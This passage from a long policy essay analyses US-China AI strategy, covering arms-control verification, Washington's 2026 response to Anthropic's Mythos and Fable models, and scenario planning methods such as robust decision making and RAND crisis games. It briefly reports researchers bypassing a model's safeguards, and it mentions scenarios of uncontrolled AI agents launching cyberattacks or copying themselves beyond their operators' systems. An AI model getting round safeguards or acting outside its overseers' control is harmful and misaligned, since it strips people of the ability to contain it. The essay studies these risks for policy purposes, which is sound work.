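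Verification only has to catch cheating often enough to make it not worthwhile. In the two-state game, suppose a country that cheats is caught in time with probability *v*, after which both countries race on equal terms. At *p* = 5 percent, cheating brings 0.45 if it succeeds and −0.26 if it fails, so it is no longer worthwhile once *v* is above about 63 percent. At *p* = 3 percent, inspectors would have to catch 92 percent of cheats. Two governments that both think AI is very dangerous could therefore rely on fairly weak inspections, while governments that think the danger is small would need inspections so intrusive that they would probably refuse them.

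Detecting a violation in time is hard. If a secret project needs six months to produce a decisive system, inspectors have to find it and the other country has to respond within those six months. Faster progress in AI shortens this period, so an inspection system that is fast enough in 2027 might be too slow in 2029.

### The fear that an agreement binds only one side

Americans who oppose limits have a strong argument from history. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention banned them worldwide from 1975. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An AI agreement without verification could fail in the same way, especially since American courts, journalists and employees would expose violations at home that might stay hidden in China.

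The case is less clear than it first appears. The United States had given up those weapons for its own reasons and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by acting alone. A country that holds back on frontier AI could lose much more, if the dominance doctrine is right about what the winner gains. If the technology can't be controlled, a country that cheats gains nothing worth having, but everyone else may suffer from the disaster it causes.

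Beijing has the same fear about Washington. A freeze at present levels would leave American companies ahead and the chip controls in place. Chinese leaders would also remember that Washington left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after agreeing to it. If, as Salib argues, China will not accept being permanently second, an agreement has to let it compete somewhere. It might do so by limiting the most dangerous kinds of training and leaving competition in applications open.

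According to AsiaOne, Bessent already treats the military understanding as separate from the competition for a lead. That position is coherent if the limits don't slow anyone down. Rival airlines, for example, compete on routes and prices while sharing reports of near collisions. The position becomes harder to maintain if the limits slow development, since the follower could use a pause to catch up.

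Some cooperation needs neither trust nor inspections, because each side benefits even if the other cheats. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Sharing methods for aligning AI could benefit both sides in the same way. The main objection is that a method that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful, including to an army, so sharing it could help a rival catch up.

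A government can also regulate its own laboratories without waiting for its rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the opposing belief that abandoning safety oversight will bring security through dominance. Abiri replies that leads disappear too quickly to justify the sacrifice, that clear rules often help innovation, and that unregulated AI gives adversaries better tools for propaganda and biological attack. The point about short leads is persuasive for models that a rival can soon copy. Whether rules help innovation surely depends on the rule. A requirement to secure weights against theft protects the lead as well as the public, whereas a six-month wait before every release would use up most of the current US lead.

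The narrowest agreements therefore look the most achievable: a working channel for reporting incidents, shared testing methods, and protection for nuclear command systems. They would do little to stop a race to superintelligence, but they would give officials practice in reporting honestly and checking what they are told, which a larger agreement would require. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed on a written definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, each government could at least tell when the other had broken the agreement.

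## Why the pace of change upsets strategy

If Trump and Xi agreed in December on what counts as an AI incident, laboratories might release models by March that misbehave in ways the definition doesn't cover. Any policy has this problem if it takes longer to make than the technology takes to change. Officials have to notice a development, assess it, decide what to do, write rules and carry them out, and no one can see whether the policy worked until later.

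The EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The US Commerce Department took a year to stop Nvidia from selling China slightly modified chips. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview came only two months after the company's previous best model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and its successor followed two months later.

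### The American response to Mythos

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, which was the main reason Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. On 7 April the company announced the model and offered it to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software. Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

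On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Agencies also had to create a classified benchmark to decide which models qualified. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

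A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

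| Stage | Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First internal use (24 February) to announcement (7 April) | 42 |
| Assessing and deciding | Announcement to signed order (2 June) | 56 |
| Writing the rules | Order to finished framework (31 July) | 59 |
| Carrying them out | From August | Not public |
| Seeing results | None published by early December | Over four months so far |

The first three stages took 157 days, which is quick for a government. Officials may have noticed sooner than the table suggests, because Anthropic let government organisations test the model and was already talking to American officials by the time of the announcement. But Anthropic released the next generation 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, a week after the order and 52 days before the framework.

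### Assumptions that expire

When Mythos Preview appeared, the danger seemed to come from one American company's model with few users. The voluntary American framework still reflects that situation. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that it excludes models that anyone can download (Coleman, 2026). Less than two months after the agencies finished the framework, Zhipu's open-weight model had reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits. The framework could never have bound a Chinese company, but it was now much less plausible that Washington could manage the danger by talking to a few American laboratories.

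If each new generation of models has a probability *q* of making such an assumption false, the assumption survives *n* generations with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Suppose *q* is 20 percent and a new generation arrives every two months. An assumption behind a policy that takes five months to make has a 64 percent chance of surviving the two generations released in that time. An assumption behind a law that takes 39 months has to survive 19 generations, and its chance falls to about 1 percent. If *q* is only 1 percent, the law's assumption has an 83 percent chance of surviving. The assumption that software contains flaws is durable in this way, unlike the assumption that only one company can find them cheaply.

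The order lets the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold for a covered model and revise it as models improve, which avoids one assumption that could go out of date. But the public text doesn't define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Developers therefore can't tell from the order whether it applies to the models they are training.

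### What laboratories know first

Laboratories see a model's abilities before governments do, and for some questions they may be the only ones with access to the evidence. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside companies, which could leave the government unprepared for a sudden acceleration.

The 30-day window narrows this gap but can delay everyone else's access. If Anthropic had given the government Mythos Preview on 24 February and made everyone else wait the full 30 days, its partners could have started using it on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. In fact, many of them had already been using it for several weeks by then. Giving the government a longer look would have left them less time to repair their software.

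The 30-day window also depends on a planned release, so it never begins if a company keeps a model for its own researchers, although the company can still ask whether the model qualifies. According to Axios, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry most about internal models.

Governments also know things that laboratories don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions governments' access to classified intelligence and their expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When the Commerce Department acted on 12 June, its letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so the company had to work out which report had caused it.

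The public may now know less than either. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to the Commerce Department's testing body, presumably CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI still published its findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any halt was incomplete.

### Money committed before the facts are in

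Governments and companies have to pay for some projects years before they can use them. TSMC announced its first chip factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Construction of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia started in 2013, and the reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

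Government computing is faster but still slow by AI standards. In 2025, American national laboratories announced two supercomputers for Los Alamos in 2027 and another, Discovery, for Oak Ridge in 2028, according to CSET (2025). One of the Los Alamos machines will simulate nuclear weapons, and both depend on "anticipated future funding".

A laboratory might order a machine equal to 10 percent of one quarter's sales of AI computing power. If those sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the machine would equal about 0.6 percent of a quarter's sales when it was delivered three years later (10 / 2.5³). The laboratory can reduce this problem by choosing the chips late in the project, but it still has to commit money and a site at the start.

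The harm from a wrong forecast depends on what else the buyer can do with the asset. TSMC committed to building a factory in Arizona before ChatGPT existed, but a factory designed to make chips for phones and computers can also make AI chips. A power station is even more flexible, because homes and steelworks can use its electricity if data centres don't. An air force that orders a crewed fighter for the late 2030s is more exposed, because it has to guess how well AI will fly aircraft by then. It can't avoid the guess by waiting, because development takes years and starts only when it places the order.

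### What reversals teach

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Washington's actions together amount to a licensing system in all but name. The order disclaimed licensing, yet ten days later the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved.

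Technology companies had counted on Trump's hands-off approach. By late June, some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). OpenAI objected to the access process becoming a permanent default but complied. So companies had learned not to take the word "voluntary" at face value and to take the government's power to punish them more seriously.

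Foreign customers have more reason to look for other suppliers, and the suspension affected them without warning. A hypothetical foreign bank could spend $100 million building its systems around American models and gain $20 million for each year it kept access. If the probability of permanently losing access at the end of each year is *r*, the bank can expect to keep access for 1/*r* years. Ignoring interest, the investment pays off only if *r* is below 20 percent. An 18-day suspension could raise the bank's estimate of *r* above 20 percent even though service came back, and a Chinese model it can download would then look safer. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

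Allied governments can't plan around the framework because they can't read it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, lists as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

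Beijing has seen similar reversals on chips such as the H20. Chinese negotiators therefore have some reason to doubt that an American promise will outlast the circumstances that produced it. They also have reason to doubt American threats, which makes it harder for Washington to deter Beijing.

### How much pace explains

If Anthropic had taken twice as long to follow Mythos Preview with a public model, 126 days instead of 63, Fable 5 would have appeared on 11 August, after the framework was ready, and the government could have reviewed it under agreed procedures. The dispute might still have happened, because American officials tested the safeguards before the June release and Amazon still found a way around them.

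The pace of change doesn't explain why the government lacked rules in the first place. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would also have created an export-control category for model weights, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Without the rule, the Trump administration had to use export law in a way the essay describes as strained.

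*Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft of the new order because he thought it was too regulatory. It describes the signed version as a victory for the administration's safety faction. The main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. That compromise may have suited developers, but faster progress in AI doesn't make models quicker to test.

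The withdrawal is the hardest step to explain by pace, because the government acted only three days after the release. It had no agreed threshold for how serious a bypassed safeguard must be to justify withdrawing a model. It had also been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell whether safety or hostility to the company motivated it. The government treated OpenAI more leniently two weeks later, but that fits either explanation, because OpenAI had agreed to limit its model before release.

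The government also chose secrecy. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it found about the framework, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It is reasonable to keep a cyber benchmark classified, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument is weaker for hiding who may take part or what rights they have.

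Some inputs also change slowly enough to plan around. An intelligence agency can see a chip factory years before it produces anything, and a grid operator knows roughly how much power it can add by 2028. Rhodium could therefore project a range for the American advantage in compute to 2030. Nobody can predict with similar confidence what a model trained on that compute will be able to do.

The pace of change explains much of the first two difficulties, the outdated assumptions and the gap in knowledge. It also makes long-lived investments riskier, but political conflict and a lack of legislation contributed at least as much to the reversals of 2026. If the technology had developed more slowly, the administration would have had more time, but it would not have been more consistent.

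### Whether China's planners cope better

China has sometimes written binding rules quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect in August. That was about as fast as the American response to Mythos, but Chinese officials took comments on their draft and softened several requirements. They also called the rules "interim measures", so later changes were easier to expect.

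China also does well with inputs that take years to build. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added roughly 50. Much of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which generate power only part of the time, but the difference is still very large. Planners can keep expanding the electricity supply without knowing which AI model will lead in 2030.

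China's planners are no better at foreseeing how AI will develop. Their 2017 AI plan left large language models off its headline list of technologies. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese local governments and companies had rushed to build data centres, many of which stood unused. Many had been built to train models, just as demand was shifting toward running them, which often requires data centres closer to customers.

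Beijing also reverses its policies. It cracked down on its technology companies in 2020, but in February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma to a meeting meant to reassure private business. Five-year plans did not protect companies from the crackdown, and investors in Chinese AI have to allow for another reversal.

A fair comparison is difficult because American failures are easier to see. Courts, journalists and companies exposed the problems of June 2026 within days, whereas a similar dispute between Beijing and a Chinese laboratory might stay hidden. China has also had an easier task as the follower. Chinese officials had about five months to study the American experience before Zhipu had a model comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking. Beijing would not have that advance warning if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

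## How to choose a strategy when the future cannot be forecast

Officials in Washington and Beijing have to choose AI policies now, without knowing what the best models will be able to do in 2030. They can still choose sensibly by looking for policies that do tolerably well in several different futures, and by deciding beforehand what evidence would make them change course.

### Eight possible worlds

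*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, offers a way to compare such futures. Jake Sullivan is a former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They think every confident argument about AI policy rests on hidden assumptions about the future. People who want to put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs will build on one another and be hard to copy. Those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

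Three questions bring these assumptions into the open:

1. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", reaching a limit for some time and remaining far better at some tasks than at others?
2. Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption because it expects to copy American advances later?

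With two answers to each question, there are eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2).

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use an unrivalled lead with restraint |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare the country for powerful AI in many hands |
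| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and get good systems into wide use |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safe, shared prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

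In World One, Washington might start a second Manhattan Project, either as a single project, which is easier to secure, or as several competing laboratories, which may get results sooner. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect weights and data centres against theft and sabotage. It would also have a strong reason to discuss loss of control with China, although Sullivan and Feldman expect any agreement on mutual restraint to be fragile. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan said the heads of major American laboratories would say we already live in World One.

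World Two differs from World One only in that China is not racing. The United States would therefore not need an emergency mobilisation and could slow down for safety without asking other countries to do the same. Its main difficulty would be persuading them to trust it with so much power. Sullivan and Feldman add that China would probably begin racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. World Two could then become something like World One when the stakes were highest.

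In World Seven, neither country could keep an advantage in models for long, so they would compete to spread their systems first. Washington would help pay for data centres and networks in other countries. It might also release safe versions of important models for anyone to use, because it would gain little from secrecy. Investors would probably spend too little on research if copiers took the profits, but the United States would still have to innovate as fast as China to protect itself.

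Export controls show how much the right policy depends on which world emerges. They are essential in World One and valuable in World Five. In World Seven they help less and could hamper the spread of American systems. In World Three their value depends on why catching up is easy. If China has built good chips of its own, controls on chips are nearly useless, but if it is distilling or stealing American models, the controls can still gain time.

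### From a base case to a policy

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each proposed policy makes sense there. Officials would then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, including those they consider unlikely. Next, they would identify which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. Intelligence agencies would track how fast the frontier advances, how quickly others replicate new abilities, and how Chinese investment shifts, and would update the odds of each world.

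The later steps matter more than the first, because even the most likely world may be fairly unlikely. Suppose a government puts the chance of superintelligence, of easy catch-up and of a racing China at 60 percent each, and treats them as independent. The most likely world is then World Three, at about 22 percent (0.6³). If the government's policy fits only this base case, it has a nearly four in five chance of facing a different world.

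The answers also aren't independent, because China is more likely to race if superintelligence looks close. If the chance that China races rises to 90 percent whenever superintelligence is possible, the probability of World One increases from 14 to 22 percent, and that of World Three from 22 to 32 percent. An official who estimates each answer separately could therefore underestimate how likely the most dangerous worlds are.

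The essay is less helpful about priorities. Sullivan and Feldman list things that will matter in most worlds, including compute, energy, research, talent, manufacturing, robotics, risk management, exports and allies. The list covers most of what a government could spend money on for AI, so a budget office can't use it to decide what to cut.

### Testing one plan against many futures

Robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at the RAND Corporation, considers hundreds or thousands of possible worlds instead of eight. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual "predict-then-act" approach, in which analysts agree on a forecast and then find the best policy for it. Under deep uncertainty, people using that approach tend either to deadlock over the forecast or to trust it too much and choose a plan that fails when the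 forecast is wrong. RDM starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail.

The method has four steps, which RAND followed with a water agency in Southern California:

1. Officials and analysts define the goals, the choices and the uncertainties. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and ignored climate change.
2. A computer model calculates how the plan would perform under many sets of assumptions. RAND used 200 cases that varied the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's success in carrying out its plan, among other things.
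3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail. It failed in 120 cases, where failure meant costing at least 20 percent more than the best estimate. High costs arose only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, less of it seeped into the ground, and climate change hurt imports more than expected.
4. Officials compare ways to fix the weakness, and repeat the process if necessary. If the agency kept its plan but checked every five years whether water was running short, and acted once the gap passed a set size, the number of failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage early on brought it down to 25, and the agency chose that version.

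Most of the improvement came from deciding in advance when to change the plan. The method also won support from customers who doubted climate change, because they didn't have to accept any particular forecast.

A second case shows how one unexamined assumption can reverse a conclusion. In 2007 Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money because they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a big attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. American AI strategies often include a similar assumption about what a future government will do, such as use a lead in AI to work on safety.

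For AI, an analyst could vary the growth of Chinese chip output, the amount of smuggling, the speed of copying and the pace of AI research, and look for the combinations in which chip controls fail. Sytsma's 4,000 simulations of an economic lead already do something close to this. As in those simulations, the share of runs that fail isn't the probability of failure, so the 120 failures in the water study don't mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing.

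RDM would be harder to apply to AI than to water planning, since nobody has a trusted model of how AI capability becomes power. But RDM uses a model to show which consequences follow from which assumptions, so several rival models could take the place of a trusted one. Lempert's slides for Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) recommend the method where uncertainty is deep, the problem is complex and there are many ways to hedge. If a government has only two options and can't combine them, RDM can show when each would fail but can't produce a safer third option.

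*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using robust decision making (RDM) to govern frontier AI. It argues that companies' safety policies work well for deciding whether one company should release a model, but adapt poorly to shocks that affect everyone.

### A choice with two worlds

A small example shows how people who disagree about the odds can still agree on a policy. Suppose that a lead in AI will turn out to be either decisive or temporary. A government can race all out, put adoption first or mix the two, and it scores each policy by how much power the country would gain relative to its rival. A policy's regret in each case is the gap between its score and the best score any of the three policies gets in that case.

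| Policy | Score if decisive | Score if fleeting | Regret if decisive | Regret if fleeting | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out race | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Adoption first | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mixed policy is never best in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret. A government that refused to estimate probabilities could choose it for that reason alone.

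If *p* is the probability that a lead is decisive, the expected scores are:

- all-out race: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- adoption first: 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 8*p*
- mixed: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + *p*

The mixed policy beats adoption when *p* is above 2/9, or about 22 percent, and beats the race when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. Two officials who put *p* at 25 and 55 percent disagree a lot but should vote for the same policy. Someone who wants an all-out race has to argue that *p* is above 57 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to doubt that it is: very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was slightly behind.

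A well-known weakness of regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds a crash programme that scores 16 if a lead is decisive and 0 if it is fleeting. The best score in the decisive world is now 16, so the mixed policy's largest regret rises to 9. The race's largest regret is still 6, which is now the smallest of the four. Someone who wanted a race could therefore win the argument by proposing a more extreme option, so a government should also check the expected scores.

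The rival is also likely to respond to the chosen strategy, which the table ignores. If China answered an all-out race with one of its own, cutting the race's score in the decisive world from 10 to 6, the mixed policy would be better in both worlds. Root (2026) models such responses for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of the model, mutual cooperation brings the most growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of a "wonder weapon" makes this worse, while shared dangers could make cooperation possible, much as in the earlier two-state game.

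Scoring a policy requires deciding what it is for. The next table keeps the same worlds and policies but changes the goal. In each pair, the first score applies if a lead is decisive and the second if it is fleeting.

| End | All-out race | Adoption first | Mixed | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power relative to the rival | 10, 2 | 0, 8 | 7, 6 | Depends on the odds |
| First to superintelligence | 10, 7 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | Race in both worlds |
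| Largest productivity gain | 5, 2 | 6, 8 | 5, 6 | Adoption in both worlds |

For the last two ends, the probability that a lead is decisive does not affect the choice of strategy. Officials who think they disagree about forecasts may instead disagree about ends, in which case more intelligence about China or evidence about AI would not resolve the disagreement. A government that promises "dominance" without defining it can't fill in any row of this table.

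### RAND's crisis exercises

Some choices will come in a crisis that no one has modelled. RAND rehearses these choices in its "Day After" exercises, two-hour games in which 10 to 16 people usually play members of the National Security Council and advise the president. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios by the time it published its first report on the series in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of games.

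Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six games in which American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would keep an advantage wanted an aggressive response, even at some risk to stability. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

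The players still disagreed even though the scenario specified what China was doing, which real officials would have to infer. So even with perfect intelligence about Beijing's aims, an American government would remain divided if its members held different beliefs about what a lead is worth and whether AI can be controlled.

In another scenario, the players face a huge cyberattack and learn only in the second round that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They asked for ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the attack. RAND also ran ten games about an AI-generated pandemic, with 119 participants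 in all (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). RAND Europe and its partners ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals exploited a government-backed model (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis, because RAND wrote the scenarios and the published reports cover only a few runs of each. They are better evidence about what experienced people find they lack. RAND has a sound reason for running them, since it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, and a government can prepare for several crises without predicting which will come. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, likewise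 want officials to prepare whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's progress.

Some RAND analysts have proposed strategies meant to work in many futures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, developing counters to AI-enabled weapons, and keeping the government's long-term options open, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that the United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but would still have the United States invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and ends with "no-regret" steps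 that could serve as a foundation for any of them.

We can test how robust these strategies are against the five national security problems that Mitre (2025) presented to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. AGI might produce a sudden wonder weapon, shift the balance of power, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, act as an independent power, or make the period before its arrival unstable. Better defences and backup systems would help with the last three in almost any future, but they would help less if a rival gained a wonder weapon that no existing defence could stop. In the two-world example, resilience might score 4 if a lead is decisive and 7 if it is fleeting, which makes it a good hedge but not a safe choice in every world.

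### Signposts for the five uncertainties

A hedged policy should change as evidence arrives, and the two-world example shows how strong that evidence has to be. A government that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 40 percent (odds of 2 to 3) should switch to an all-out race if that chance rises to 57 percent (odds of 4 to 3). Evidence twice as likely in the decisive world as in the fleeting one would raise it that far. The government should switch to adoption first if the chance falls to 22 percent, which would take evidence about 2.3 times as likely in the fleeting world as in the decisive one.

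Sullivan and Feldman name things to watch but set no thresholds. The table offers one signpost for each of the five uncertainties. Its numbers are starting points for debate, but a government that rejects them would need to propose others.

| Uncertainty | What to measure | Threshold | Policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far and how fast AI will advance | How much faster laboratories improve their models than before, as outside assessors estimate it | Three times as fast at two laboratories | Require laboratories to report internal models, and move money from projects due after 2030 to defences that can be ready within a year |
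| How long a lead lasts | Time a Chinese model takes to match the best American one on unpublished tests | Under three months for three flagship models in a row | Stop relying on a lead for protection, and plan for rivals to have each new ability within three months |
| What a lead is worth | Share of serious flaws in power grids and large banks that operators repair before a rival's model can find them | Under half | Spend the next increase in funding on repairs instead of a longer lead |
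| What the rival wants | Share of China's AI compute that the state has pooled for one laboratory | Over a third | Stop licensing advanced chips to China, and propose limits on training with inspections |
| Whether the technology can be controlled | Time a company takes to stop an AI that is acting outside its systems without permission | Over 24 hours in any confirmed case | Suspend the model, even for internal use, until outside evaluators clear it, and alert Beijing through the incident channel |

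The first signpost is not a benchmark because benchmarks become less useful as AI improves. METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete has saturated, according to the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government that had tied its policy to that measure would now need another. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to watch whether AI could automate much of research and work on its own for long periods. METR estimated about a twofold speed-up for Anthropic, so the threshold is not far away.

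The third signpost is easier to measure than it looks, because defenders can download a Chinese open-weight model and see which flaws it finds in their own systems. Measuring the fourth depends on secret intelligence. Before investigators could measure the fifth, they would have to define what counts as stopping an AI that may have copied itself elsewhere.

A signpost has to give at least as much warning time as the response takes. The American response to Mythos took 157 days from the model's first internal use to a finished framework, so a signpost with three months' warning would have come too late. Officials can shorten the response by drafting rules before they need them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan recommended developing rules and tools for the government to use when necessary, and predicted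 that Congress would act only after AI had caused real-world effects.

Publishing the evidence could also make a race more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states are more inclined to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible, and a pause is rational in more cases when they are moderately uncertain. A public announcement that AI research had tripled in speed might therefore push Beijing to race. But a secret threshold can't reassure Beijing or help companies plan, so a government might publish the thresholds and keep some of the measurements secret.

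### Objections

Questions with only two answers leave out the cases in between, and the truth may well be one of those. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, and to arrive much earlier in some fields than in others. China could find it easy to copy a model but hard to run a million copies of it. Sullivan and Feldman concede that each question could be a scale, and suggest using probabilities to handle this. Probabilities help when a middle case calls for a policy between the extremes, but not when it needs a policy of its own, such as protecting banks and power grids because AI has become superhuman at hacking and little else.

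The eight worlds also leave out two of the five uncertainties: whether a lead can be turned into wealth or power, and whether anyone can control superintelligence. An American monopoly on superintelligence could be a triumph or a disaster, depending on whether the system is obedient. Sullivan and Feldman say they might later add a distinction between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence. It would be better to add it now, because a government has to decide how fast to develop superintelligence before it knows which kind it is building. Adding both uncertainties as yes-or-no questions would make 32 worlds, too many for officials to discuss one by one but few for a computer running RDM.

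Another objection is that the framework is built around American aims. Sullivan and Feldman define success as American and allied security, prosperity and democratic values, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution remarked that Sullivan takes the value of American leadership for granted. A planner in Beijing could use the same eight worlds but would score them differently, and might rank World Two, with its American monopoly, among the worst. A country like Canada would need different questions, such as whether the United States will keep selling it access to the best models. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day scenario exercise that the Canadian government has already held.

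This is a fair criticism of the scores, but the method still works for any government that states its ends. The harder problem is that a policy can be robust for one country and make the world more dangerous. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) starts from broader ends: people should keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rivals need enough stability between them to make that possible. Officials could add a row for these ends and reject policies that do very badly on it.

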